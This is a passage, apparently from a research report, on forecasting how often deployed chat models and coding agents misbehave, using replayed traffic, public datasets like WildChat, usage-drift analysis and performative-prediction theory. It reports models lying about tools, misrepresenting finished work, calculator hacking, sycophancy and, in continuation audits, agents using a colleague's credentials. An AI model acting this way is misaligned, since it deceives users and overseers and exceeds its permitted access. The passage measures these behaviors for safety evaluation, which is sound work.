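In the companion paper, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44× for WildChat and 1.75× for recent private conversations. These averages cover only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the models for which OpenAI could also replay a predecessor's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll also included o3 and GPT-5, so the two analyses' figures aren't interchangeable. For dishonesty and other misaligned behaviors, the average error was 2.5× with three models and 3.6× with five. If both are simple averages over much the same behaviors, the error for the two added models must have been about 5×.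 An outsider who relied on the three-model figure would have underestimated the error for o3 and GPT-5.

WildChat captured some differences between models. For each of 18 behaviors, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and by their live rates, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at about its live rate, although the old conversations came from models that didn't do this. But when Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

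If the developer has published rates for the previous model, an outsider may be able to simply use those as estimates for the new one. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gave a median error of 1.5×, as described earlier. The WildChat figures are means, so the comparison isn't exact, but old published rates would probably be hard to improve on. WildChat is more useful when a developer has published nothing, or when an evaluator wants to test for a behavior that the developer doesn't report.

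The published accuracy is also probably a best case. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the same safeguards and sampling system that OpenAI used for live traffic. An outsider would normally use the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt, tools or filters. Differences between the replay and the product caused the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts, and an outsider is less able to avoid those differences.

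### Hidden reasoning and missing tools

To match an outsider's position more closely, Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without the model's reasoning. The average error for misaligned behaviors rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as established fact, roughly tripled.

Missing tools seem to be a larger problem. In the WildChat sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviors as most relevant to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that forecasting errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors.

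That figure can't be on the same scale as their other averages. These six are among the eight misaligned behaviors whose average error was 3.6×. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if the six had errors 37 times as large as the rest, the average for the eight would be at least 28×. Sheahan and Carroll don't explain how they calculated the figure. They also found significantly larger errors on these behaviors with a score based on the negative log-likelihood, but that score penalizes mistakes on common behaviors more heavily, and fabricated facts and lying about tools are among the most common in the study. WildChat is probably worse at forecasting this group, but how much worse is unclear.

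Even these comparisons used ChatGPT traffic, where most conversations involve far less tool use than a coding agent's work. For agents, outsiders need different records:

- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions, with 2 million tool calls, from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.
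- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines sessions from SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had uploaded to GitHub, a site for sharing code, for a total of 20,574 sessions.
- *AgentLogs* (2026) is much larger, with 635,886 sessions, but covers only agents that ran on GitHub's own servers and worked on public projects.

All three leave out work on private code, where an agent might find a company's passwords or customer data. *Trace2Eval* (2026) draws on private use by building a coding benchmark from the histories of users who consented to research, but its public materials don't include the full histories, so outsiders can't replay them.

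In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue each one, writing both the user's messages and the results of tool calls. The auditor steered the agent toward one of three situations, such as finding a colleague's login credentials after its own had failed. A judge model compared a subset of these audits with other real sessions and picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the audits' source sessions 43% of the time and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. The comparison of audits with their sources rests on just ten sessions, but it suggests that starting from a real session makes a test much more convincing.

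The audits don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. The agents showed the behavior in 1% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and situation, but Lim and Neo created those situations and didn't measure how often they occur. They also excluded sessions that already had misconduct labels and limited how many came from any one project. Both choices help when comparing models but make the sample less representative.

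### Ranking models from four laboratories

Anyone can replay WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between companies that can't see one another's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs. The labs have different rules about what content is allowed, so the researchers dropped OpenAI's categories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned.

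They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations, which tests for serious misconduct such as deception and undermining human oversight. Across the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Moving one model by two places would produce the same difference.

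WildChat's ordinary chats and Petri's search for dangerous behavior might give the same ranking because one general tendency shapes how a model behaves both in everyday use and when the stakes are high. WildChat would then be a cheap indicator of serious risks. Alternatively, common faults such as invented facts and excessive compliance may determine much of Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement shows only that both methods measure everyday quality. Sheahan and Carroll call the second interpretation more cautious and say they don't know which is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for its most serious behaviors alone would help decide between them.

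Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll saw similar trends over time on both measures, and if newer models tend to do better on both, the rankings will partly match even if the measures have little else in common. They also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates.

An OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models in this comparison. It wasn't told which company had produced each reply, but it may have favored replies that followed rules similar to its own. When the researchers repeated the grading with a judge based on o3, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. So the result doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against a strong bias, because Anthropic researchers reported the Petri scores. However, the match covers only 11 of the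 15 models, and a bias could change the gaps between models without changing their order.

### Other developers' users

Sheahan and Carroll had live rates only for OpenAI's models, so they could not check the WildChat rates for other developers' models against actual use. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts rates as accurately for other developers' models as for OpenAI's, because it consists of older ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's newer models continue from replies written by their predecessors, while other developers' models continue from a competitor's replies, whose style may be less familiar.

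Users also bring different requests to different products. In ShareChat, Yan and colleagues found that people were seeking information in 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT and 63.3% of requests to Perplexity, which is designed for search. Claude had the largest share of technical questions. (Only 946 of the shared conversations came from Claude.)

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose sensitive requests make up 6% of a public dataset, 2% of one company's traffic and 0.5% of another's, and both companies deploy model A from the first section's invented comparison. Replaying the public dataset would give a failure rate of 0.69%. The live rates would be 0.30% at the first company and 0.15% at the second, so the forecast would be 2.3 times too high for the first and 4.6 times too high for the second. An outsider who had validated the dataset only at the first company couldn't know that the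 forecast was twice as far off at the second.

Each developer could measure the error for its own models without releasing any conversations. It would replay WildChat with a model it has already deployed, grade the responses and its live traffic with the same graders, and publish both sets of rates. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that laboratories validate public datasets this way, and that someone build newer ones with longer conversations and more tool use.

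## How use changes over time

Weights, replayed conversations and public datasets all reflect past traffic, but evaluators usually want to know how a model will behave. *Usage drift* is any change in the usage distribution over time. Some drift comes from the deployed model, because people change what they ask in response to its answers. Other drift has outside causes, such as new users, school holidays and tax deadlines.

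### Changes in the published shares

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to over 70% in mid-2025. The share of work messages therefore fell from 47% to somewhat under 30%, but a doubling of total traffic would probably have been enough to increase their number.

The mix on Claude.ai changed within three months. Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with its sample from November 2025 (the work row is what remains after the other two uses):

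| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Work | 46% | 46% |
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |

According to Anthropic, the share of the ten most common tasks had risen slightly before November, so its fall by February doesn't continue a longer trend. The ten tasks may differ between the two months, but November's ten can't have exceeded the share of February's ten, which was 19% of traffic. The share of November's ten therefore fell by at least 5 percentage points as traffic moved to other tasks.

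Anthropic attributes the change partly to coding work moving to the API and partly to new, more casual users. Coursework also fell partly because students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample. That part of the drop should reverse when they return, but the rest may last.

Shares also add up to 100%, so when one falls, others must rise. If coursework's share had fallen and the ratio of work to personal use had stayed the same, personal use would have risen from 35% to 38%. The fall in coursework could therefore explain about 3 points of the 7-point rise in personal use, even if people had not become more interested in using Claude for personal matters.

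The effect of drift depends on how much failure rates differ between the growing and shrinking kinds of use. If a model fails on 0.1% of work messages and 0.3% of other messages, a rise in the non-work share from 53% to 70% would increase its overall failure rate from 0.21% to 0.24%, or by about a sixth. In the first section's invented comparison, a rise in sensitive requests from 2% to 3% of traffic would increase model A's rate from 0.30% to 0.40%, or by a third. Safety evaluators therefore have more reason to track small, risky categories than broad ones such as personal use, but these published series cover only the broad ones.

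Data from after the spring of 2026 are sparse. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that Claude's share of daily AI-app users rose from 1.4% at the start of 2026 to 14.9% in September. This growth probably changed the mix of uses. In the February sample, the newest users had 44% of their conversations about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Anthropic publishes its usage data on the Economic Index website, which lists its latest update as June 26, 2026, so the published shares probably don't reflect the newest users.

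New kinds of work can also grow quickly. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic's staff are not typical users, but weights based on their autumn sessions would have given this work less than half its share the following spring.

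### Daily and seasonal patterns

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously, which showed how use varied over the day. People asked for news at about 7 a.m. local time and for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. Business correspondence peaked in the late morning, and recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. In Claude Code, backend architecture and debugging lost the most share at weekends, while AI agent design, automated trading and games gained the most.

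A sample should therefore cover complete cycles. Personal use, for example, is about 35% on weekdays but would average about 39% over the week if traffic were equal every day, so an evaluator who sampled only weekdays would underestimate it by 4 points. The latest 100,000 conversations from a very busy service could be even less representative, because they might all come from a few minutes when much of the world was asleep.

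A seven-day sample balances weekdays and weekends but captures only one part of the year. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, so the comparison between November and February mixes holiday effects with lasting change.

### Changes in method that look like changes in use

The reported share of personal use fell from 42% in a single week of Claude.ai conversations in February to about 39% in the June report, which combines chat with Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. If people use Cowork mainly for work, including it would lower the personal share even if nobody had changed how they chat.

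Software can also change the unit of measurement. Claude Code splits coding work into many small API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks. When a programmer moves a job from chat to Claude Code, one conversation may become dozens of records. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose 14% in API traffic and fell 18% in Claude.ai use, but the API increase may partly reflect this splitting. The ChatGPT and Claude series aren't directly comparable either, because the ChatGPT series counts messages and the Claude series counts conversations.

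Williams and colleagues point out that privacy updates can change which conversations are available for replay, so a wave of opt-outs can look like a change in use.

An evaluator can measure the break caused by a change of method by applying both methods to the same traffic. If the old classifier puts medical questions at 12% of one week's conversations and the new one puts them at 15%, then about 3 points of the jump in the published series come from the classifier. This requires running both versions for at least one period, or keeping enough old conversations to relabel.

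### Separating the mix from the model's behavior

Even with consistent measurements, a change in the overall failure rate can come from the mix of requests, the model's behavior, or both. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate such effects. Let $D_0(k)$ and $D_1(k)$ be stratum $k$'s share of traffic in an earlier and a later period, and let $p_0(k)$ and $p_1(k)$ be its failure rates. Then

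$$r_1 - r_0 = \underbrace{\sum_k \left[D_1(k) - D_0(k)\right] \frac{p_0(k) + p_1(k)}{2}}_{\text{change in mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{D_0(k) + D_1(k)}{2} \left[p_1(k) - p_0(k)\right]}_{\text{change in behavior}}$$

Suppose risky requests double their share of traffic while the model gets better at handling them:

| | Earlier share | Later share | Earlier failure rate | Later failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
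| Risky requests | 10% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Other requests | 90% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Overall** | | | **0.19%** | **0.24%** |

The change in mix adds 0.10 × 0.9% − 0.10 × 0.1%, or 0.08 percentage points. The change in behavior contributes 0.15 × (−0.2%), or −0.03 points. Together they account for the 0.05-point rise, so users saw more failures per reply even though the model improved.

The formula uses averages so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between the earlier and later mixes. The improvement would account for 0.02 points with only the earlier mix and 0.04 points with only the later one.

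The behavior effect can be much harder to measure than the mix effect. With 100,000 randomly sampled replies from each period, the standard error would be about 0.006 points for the mix effect and 0.022 points for the behavior effect. An evaluator could be confident that the change in mix had raised the failure rate, but the apparent 0.03-point improvement in behavior could easily be due to chance.

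The result also depends on how the strata are defined. For example, the risky stratum might contain severe requests, on which the model's failure rate stays at 2%, and milder ones, on which it stays at 0.5%. If severe requests fell from a third of the stratum to a fifth, the stratum's failure rate would drop from 1.0% to 0.8%, and the formula would wrongly count this as better behavior by the model. Finer strata would help, and so would giving both versions of the model the same prompts.

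Anthropic published a similar calculation comparing products instead of dates. It rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output, and one-third came from the different mix of outputs. Model choice is one possible cause of the larger part, since the most capable Claude models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a mid-range model, a gap of 0.26 points remained.

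### Testing models on prompts they weren't trained for

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied a different effect of drift, that a model trained on one set of users' prompts may do worse on another's. Their framework, LENS, uses about 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, divided by time, kind of user and location. The 12 "months" are groups of equal size in date order, not calendar months. The user groups are based on how early people started using the chatbot and how often they wrote to it.

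The researchers created 192 pairings of training data with test prompts from a later period, a different group or a different place. For each pairing, they compared two copies of the same small open-weight model, one trained on the mismatched data and the other, called the oracle, trained on data from the same source as the test prompts but excluding the prompts themselves. GPT-4o judged which copy gave the better reply. With 27 mismatched training sets and three base models, the researchers count 81 trained models.

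| Difference between training and test | Pairings | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Kind of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Similarity here is a score called MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

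The paper's abstract describes the results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three rates at which the mismatched model lost head-to-head comparisons. It doesn't measure how far quality fell, since a model whose replies were always slightly worse could lose every comparison. For time, the difference was small. The mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons, while two equally good models with the same number of ties would each have lost about 41%.

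The result for user groups is harder to explain. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often. One possible reason is that both models in the time comparisons trained on prompts from the same early months, which would make them more alike. Another is that frequent users often sent the same template with small changes. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but the oracle may still have trained on near-copies of its test prompts.

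For usage weighting, the changes in the prompts are more informative than the loss rates. Prompts became less similar as the time between them grew. Seegmiller and Preum read pairs of prompts chosen to highlight the differences, and the later prompts tended to be longer and to have more detailed formatting instructions. Updating the topic shares wouldn't correct for a change like this, because it can happen within every topic. The study didn't measure misconduct, so it can't show how quickly a published failure rate becomes outdated.

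### Variation under a single model

Williams and colleagues have more direct evidence about failure rates. The median variation in these rates was larger from week to week under one model than between successive models. Above the 75th percentile this reversed, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

The weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to its system prompts and other adjustments, as well as from changes in what people asked. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if evenly spread. At GPT-5's harassment rate of 32 per 100,000 replies, that would give four or five cases a week, and two weeks with the same true rate would often differ by a factor of two. The full sample would contain about 64 cases, so comparisons between deployments are less noisy.

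The researchers removed weeks with less than half the median sample size, which reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. They also left out GPT-5.4 because its two weeks of data didn't cover a comparable part of its deployment. Replaying prefixes from different weeks with one model and one system prompt would test whether the conversations caused the variation, since any difference larger than chance would have to come from the prefixes.

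### Choosing a window and updating the weights

For their forecasts, Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage and reduce the effect of seasons. They later concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have been better. A simple model shows the tradeoff. Suppose a stratum's share drifts by $b$ points a week and also fluctuates randomly around that trend, with a standard deviation of $s$ points. An average over the last $L$ weeks lags behind the current share by about $L/2$ weeks, so its expected squared error is roughly

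$$\frac{b^2 L^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{L}$$

This is smallest when

$$L = \left(\frac{2s^2}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Personal use of Claude.ai rose by 7 points in about 12 weeks, or 0.6 points a week. At that rate, if $s$ were 2 points (an invented figure), the best window would be about three weeks. With a drift of 0.1 points a week, it would be about nine weeks.

Even a perfect estimate of today's mix can be out of date by the time a model is released. If personal use kept rising at the same rate, its share would be 3.5 points higher after six weeks. An evaluator could extend the trend, but doing so for coursework in February would have carried the effect of a school holiday into the spring forecast. For predictable events such as tax deadlines, the previous year's pattern is a better guide, once a developer has a full year of consistent data.

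A developer can also combine both kinds of window. Older conversations add rare situations that a few recent weeks may not include, and post-stratification can reweight them to match the topic shares of the latest traffic. This corrects for changes in how common each topic is, but not for changes within a topic, such as longer prompts.

To track progress over time, a developer needs a fixed reference mix, much as a price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. In the Kitagawa example, the failure rate at the earlier mix falls from 0.19% to 0.17%, while the rate in actual use rises to 0.24%. A developer should publish both, because the fixed-mix rate shows whether the model handles the same requests better and the current rate shows how often users see failures. The developer will eventually need to update the reference mix, since it gives no weight to new kinds of use, and can then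 publish one period's results under both the old and new mixes so readers can connect the two series.

To decide when the weights need updating, an evaluator can combine new usage shares with the old failure rates:

$$\Delta = \sum_k \left[D_{\text{new}}(k) - D_{\text{old}}(k)\right] \times p_{\text{old}}(k)$$

This requires no new grading of replies. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.09 points, almost half the original failure rate, so the old estimate is out of date. A sensible threshold depends on the decision. Models A and B from the first section have equal failure rates when sensitive requests make up 6.25% of traffic. A developer choosing between them could ignore a rise in that share from 2% to 2.5%, but should recheck the shares and failure rates well before it reaches 6.25%. Comparing complete weeks would prevent false alarms from regular weekend changes in use.

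$\Delta$ can miss drift within strata, so an evaluator should also track the share of conversations that fit no category and compare the text of old and new prompts with a measure such as MAUVE. Some events justify new estimates before $\Delta$ crosses a threshold. For example, a new tool can attract requests whose share and failure rate can't be estimated from the old data.

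## When the model changes its own traffic

Some changes in what people ask, such as those around holidays and tax deadlines, happen regardless of which model is deployed, but others are caused by the model. A friendlier model may attract people who want company, and one that often refuses may lose people with sensitive questions. Traffic whose mix depends on the model is *endogenous*. The fixed usage distribution $D$ in the first section's formula then becomes $D_M$, the mix that model $M$ receives once people are using it. A replay still uses the old model's mix.

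Suppose 1% of an old model's traffic is companion conversations, in which people treat the model as a friend. A warmer model replaces it, and the share of companion conversations rises to 3%. The new model fails on 2% of replies in these conversations and 0.1% of replies elsewhere. All of these figures are invented.

| | Companion share | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old traffic | 1% | 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1% | 0.119% |
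| Live, after release | 3% | 0.03 × 2% + 0.97 × 0.1% | 0.157% |

The live rate is 1.3 times the forecast, although the replay measured both failure rates exactly. A larger sample of old conversations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong forecast. For a behavior that occurs only in companion conversations, the same change in use would triple the rate.

### How a model affects what people ask

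A model changes its traffic most quickly within a conversation, because each reply shapes the user's next message. In an invented example from Chatterji and colleagues, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers, gets a list, and then writes "10 more". The user might not have sent that message if the first list had been longer. A model's style can also affect how long people keep talking. If ending replies with a question doubled the length of companion conversations, their share of messages would rise from 1% to almost 2% with no new users.

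Over weeks or months, people learn what a model does well and how to work around its faults. Someone whose chatbot invents sources might start telling it not to in every request. An evaluation that replays those requests to a new model would include that instruction, so it could underestimate how often the new model invents sources once people stop adding the instruction.

People also choose between models. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, Anthropic found that 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, its most capable class of model, compared with 45% of educational tasks. API customers' choice of model was about twice as responsive as Claude.ai users' to the value of the task, measured by the wages of people who do it. Automatic routers make similar choices for users. One model's traffic therefore depends on which others are available, and updating one model can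 change another's failure rate by changing which prompts it receives.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

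Their central device is the *distribution map*, which takes a model with parameters $\theta$ to $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results from deploying it. If $\ell(Z; \theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $Z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

If the loss is 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise, this is the live failure rate. Perdomo and colleagues also define a *decoupled* risk, which is one model's loss on the data that another model brings about. Testing a new model by replaying an old model's conversations estimates this risk.

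A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 1 point to the real chance:

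| Forecast | Real chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| 72.2% (stable) | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75% (optimal) | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable forecast is correct. The optimal forecast is slightly too high, but it has the lower error because it pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes the result easier to predict. Similarly, a developer can lower a live failure rate by improving the replies or by causing the difficult requests to stop arriving.

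Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward like a bowl) and a small change in the model's parameters does not change the data too much. Finding the optimal model is usually much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that it requires exploring the whole distribution map, which links each possible model to the data it would produce. A developer that releases a few models a year sees only a few points on that map and never learns what traffic the rejected candidates would have received.

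The distribution map is a useful way to think about chat assistants, but the guarantees mostly don't apply to them. The training losses of large neural networks aren't strongly convex, and the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how people will react, since a new system prompt can change a chatbot's manner without changing any parameters.

The theory also assumes that a model brings about the same distribution whenever it is deployed, but chat users remember earlier models. If a reserved model disappoints people because they had grown used to an affectionate one, its traffic depends on what came before it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) drops some of the usual restrictions and lets deployment change the mix of inputs arbitrarily, so it can account for the rise in companion use from 1% to 3%. But it still assumes that deployment never creates a kind of input that was previously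 impossible, and a new model ability can make such inputs possible.

### The question that a replay answers

Search engine companies faced this problem years before ChatGPT. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied how Microsoft's Bing chose which advertisements to show. They distinguish between how a system will perform with a new model and how it would have performed if that model had been running when the data were collected. Past data can answer the second, *counterfactual* question, often with the added condition "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", which they call an *isolation assumption*.

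Williams and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for holding the old context fixed while they change the model. Bottou and colleagues explain that such a replay is valid only if the evaluator knows every step between the change and the measurement. For a single chat reply, those steps are the model, its tools and the grader, and the developer can run or simulate all of them. A whole conversation also includes the user's reactions, and Bottou and colleagues note that there is no sufficient description of how users work.

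Their alternative is to build randomness into the live system and reweight the results. They randomly varied the thresholds an ad had to meet for a prominent position, and recorded 22 million pages of search results over five weeks. To estimate the effect of a different threshold setting, they gave more weight to pages whose random thresholds would have been more likely under that setting. On a separate set of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, the measured results closely matched the estimates.

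In principle, a developer could do the same with chat, weighting each old conversation by how much more or less likely the new model would have been to write the old model's replies. The developer wouldn't need to know how users react, as long as they react the same way to the same text. In practice, the weights would be useless for long replies. If the old model were 5% more likely than the new one to choose each token of a 500-token reply, the reply's weight would be about 1 in 40 billion.

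By design, the Bing experiment also left out slow reactions, such as people gradually tiring of the ads. Bottou and colleagues randomized individual page views, not users, so the same person could see pages with high and low thresholds. They recommend tracking indirect signs of user satisfaction alongside the main result to detect when the isolation assumption is failing.

### The GPT-4o update and its aftermath

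In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it much more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

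*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version. This is good evidence that a model's manner can change how much people use it. It doesn't show how the mix of requests changed, because OpenAI published no usage shares for the few days the update was live.

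Endogenous traffic also wasn't the main reason OpenAI missed the problem. Replaying old conversations would probably have revealed the flattery if a grader had been looking for it. But users' reactions did make the A/B test misleading, because the flattery that OpenAI later had to remove apparently led some people to come back more often.

Training on ratings could make such an effect self-reinforcing. If people who enjoy flattery return more often, they will supply more of the next round of ratings, and training on those ratings will encourage more flattery. The process might settle at something like a performatively stable point, where the model suits the users who remain but isn't necessarily good for them.

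Users also reacted to the opposite change, when OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Fortune (2026) reported the following February that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day, and that some were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire it on February 13.

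That date falls between two samples in the replay study. The GPT-5.2 conversations end on January 31, and the GPT-5.4 conversations begin on March 12. From the first sample to the second, replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, while Williams and colleagues had forecast 10.6. Former GPT-4o users who moved to the newer models may have contributed to the rise, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If they received 0.1% of the replies, about one in five of those replies would have to encourage emotional reliance to produce the whole increase. They could account for more of it if they wrote much more than other people.

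### New abilities and experienced users

The evidence that new abilities create new uses is more straightforward. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia requests, most of which involve making or analyzing images, rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% between July 2024 and July 2025. The share spiked in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image-generation features, and then settled well above its earlier level. Given the timing, the new features probably caused the increase. An evaluation that replayed messages from before the release would have given image requests less than a third of their later weight, and those requests would have come from people using the older tools.

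Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users by sign-up date and found that most of the shift from work to personal messages came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users joining. The data can't show how much the models contributed to this shift. Every group also sent more messages over time, which the researchers attribute to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses for existing abilities.

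If people learn to use a model better, its failure rate could fall without any change to the model. Anthropic looked for such learning by comparing Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. It used Claude to classify each conversation as successful or not, and the experienced users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. Part of the gap arose because they brought different tasks. Their typical requests included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus or sports scores. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points, or about 4 with further controls for the model, country and type of use.

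The remaining gap could reflect learning, or it could reflect who signed up early and who stayed. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 10 of the more successful people and 30 of the less successful ones leave within six months, the average among those who remain is 73%, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both kinds of selection. Following the same people from their first week would separate learning from selection much better than comparing old and new users at one moment.

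Anthropic's study measured success rather than misconduct, so it doesn't show that experienced users see fewer false claims or harmful replies. They may even see more of some kinds, because harder tasks give a model more opportunities to misreport its work.

### Reasons to discount the small prefix error

OpenAI's results seem to suggest that all this matters little in practice. For GPT-5.4, the error from using the previous model's conversations was at most about 2.5×, and simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

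However, an error of that size can occur even when use changes a lot. In the companion example, one kind of use tripled, but the overall forecast was off by only 1.3×. The error would reach 3× only for a behavior that occurred solely in companion conversations. A low prefix error across most of OpenAI's 20 behaviors therefore shows that changes in use didn't greatly affect those rates, but not that use stayed the same.

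GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also similar products, both Thinking models from one series, so users had little reason to approach them differently. Replacing a reserved model with an affectionate one, or adding long-term memory, would be a harder test. Williams and colleagues also measured GPT-5.4's traffic only 7 to 21 days after its release. Bottou and colleagues say that users' reactions to a search engine take a few weeks to become measurable, so two weeks of data could easily miss a slow change in who uses a chatbot and why.

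The finding about extra turns is preliminary, and Williams and colleagues published no figures for it. It is least reassuring about emotional reliance and about models that give in after a user complains several times.

### Ways to measure the reaction

A developer can try to include users' reactions in the test, either by simulating them or by observing real ones. The methods capture different parts of the reaction:

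| Method | Next messages in a conversation | Habits of existing users | People who join or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old traffic | No | No | No |
| Simulated users | Approximately | No | No |
| Staged release | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Random assignment | Yes | Yes, if it lasts long enough | Leavers only |

Simulated users are language models that play the user's part after the new model replies. Of the options in the table, only simulated users and the replay expose no real person to the new model. The developer can check simulated users by having them respond to the old model's replies in past conversations and comparing their messages with what people wrote. It should also check when they stop, because a simulated user that never quits would make every conversation too long. Even a perfect simulation of these conversations wouldn't predict who will sign up next month.

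In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group and expands access if nothing goes wrong. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned in some cases to add an "alpha" phase for people who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers should be good at finding faults, but they are probably keener on new models than other people, so their conversations are a poor guide to the mix of conversations after full release.

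Random assignment, as in an A/B test, avoids that problem. When the model affects its own traffic, the developer should assign each user to one model for weeks, because switching between models would mix their effects. The analysis should also count everyone assigned to each model, including those who stop using it. If it counts only those who stay, a model that drives away dissatisfied users will appear to satisfy its users more than it does.

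The MIT Media Lab describes a similar division of labor in its research with OpenAI on emotional wellbeing, which uses platform data to observe how people naturally use ChatGPT and controlled studies to isolate causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a monthlong study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation might arise because people who are already struggling use ChatGPT more.

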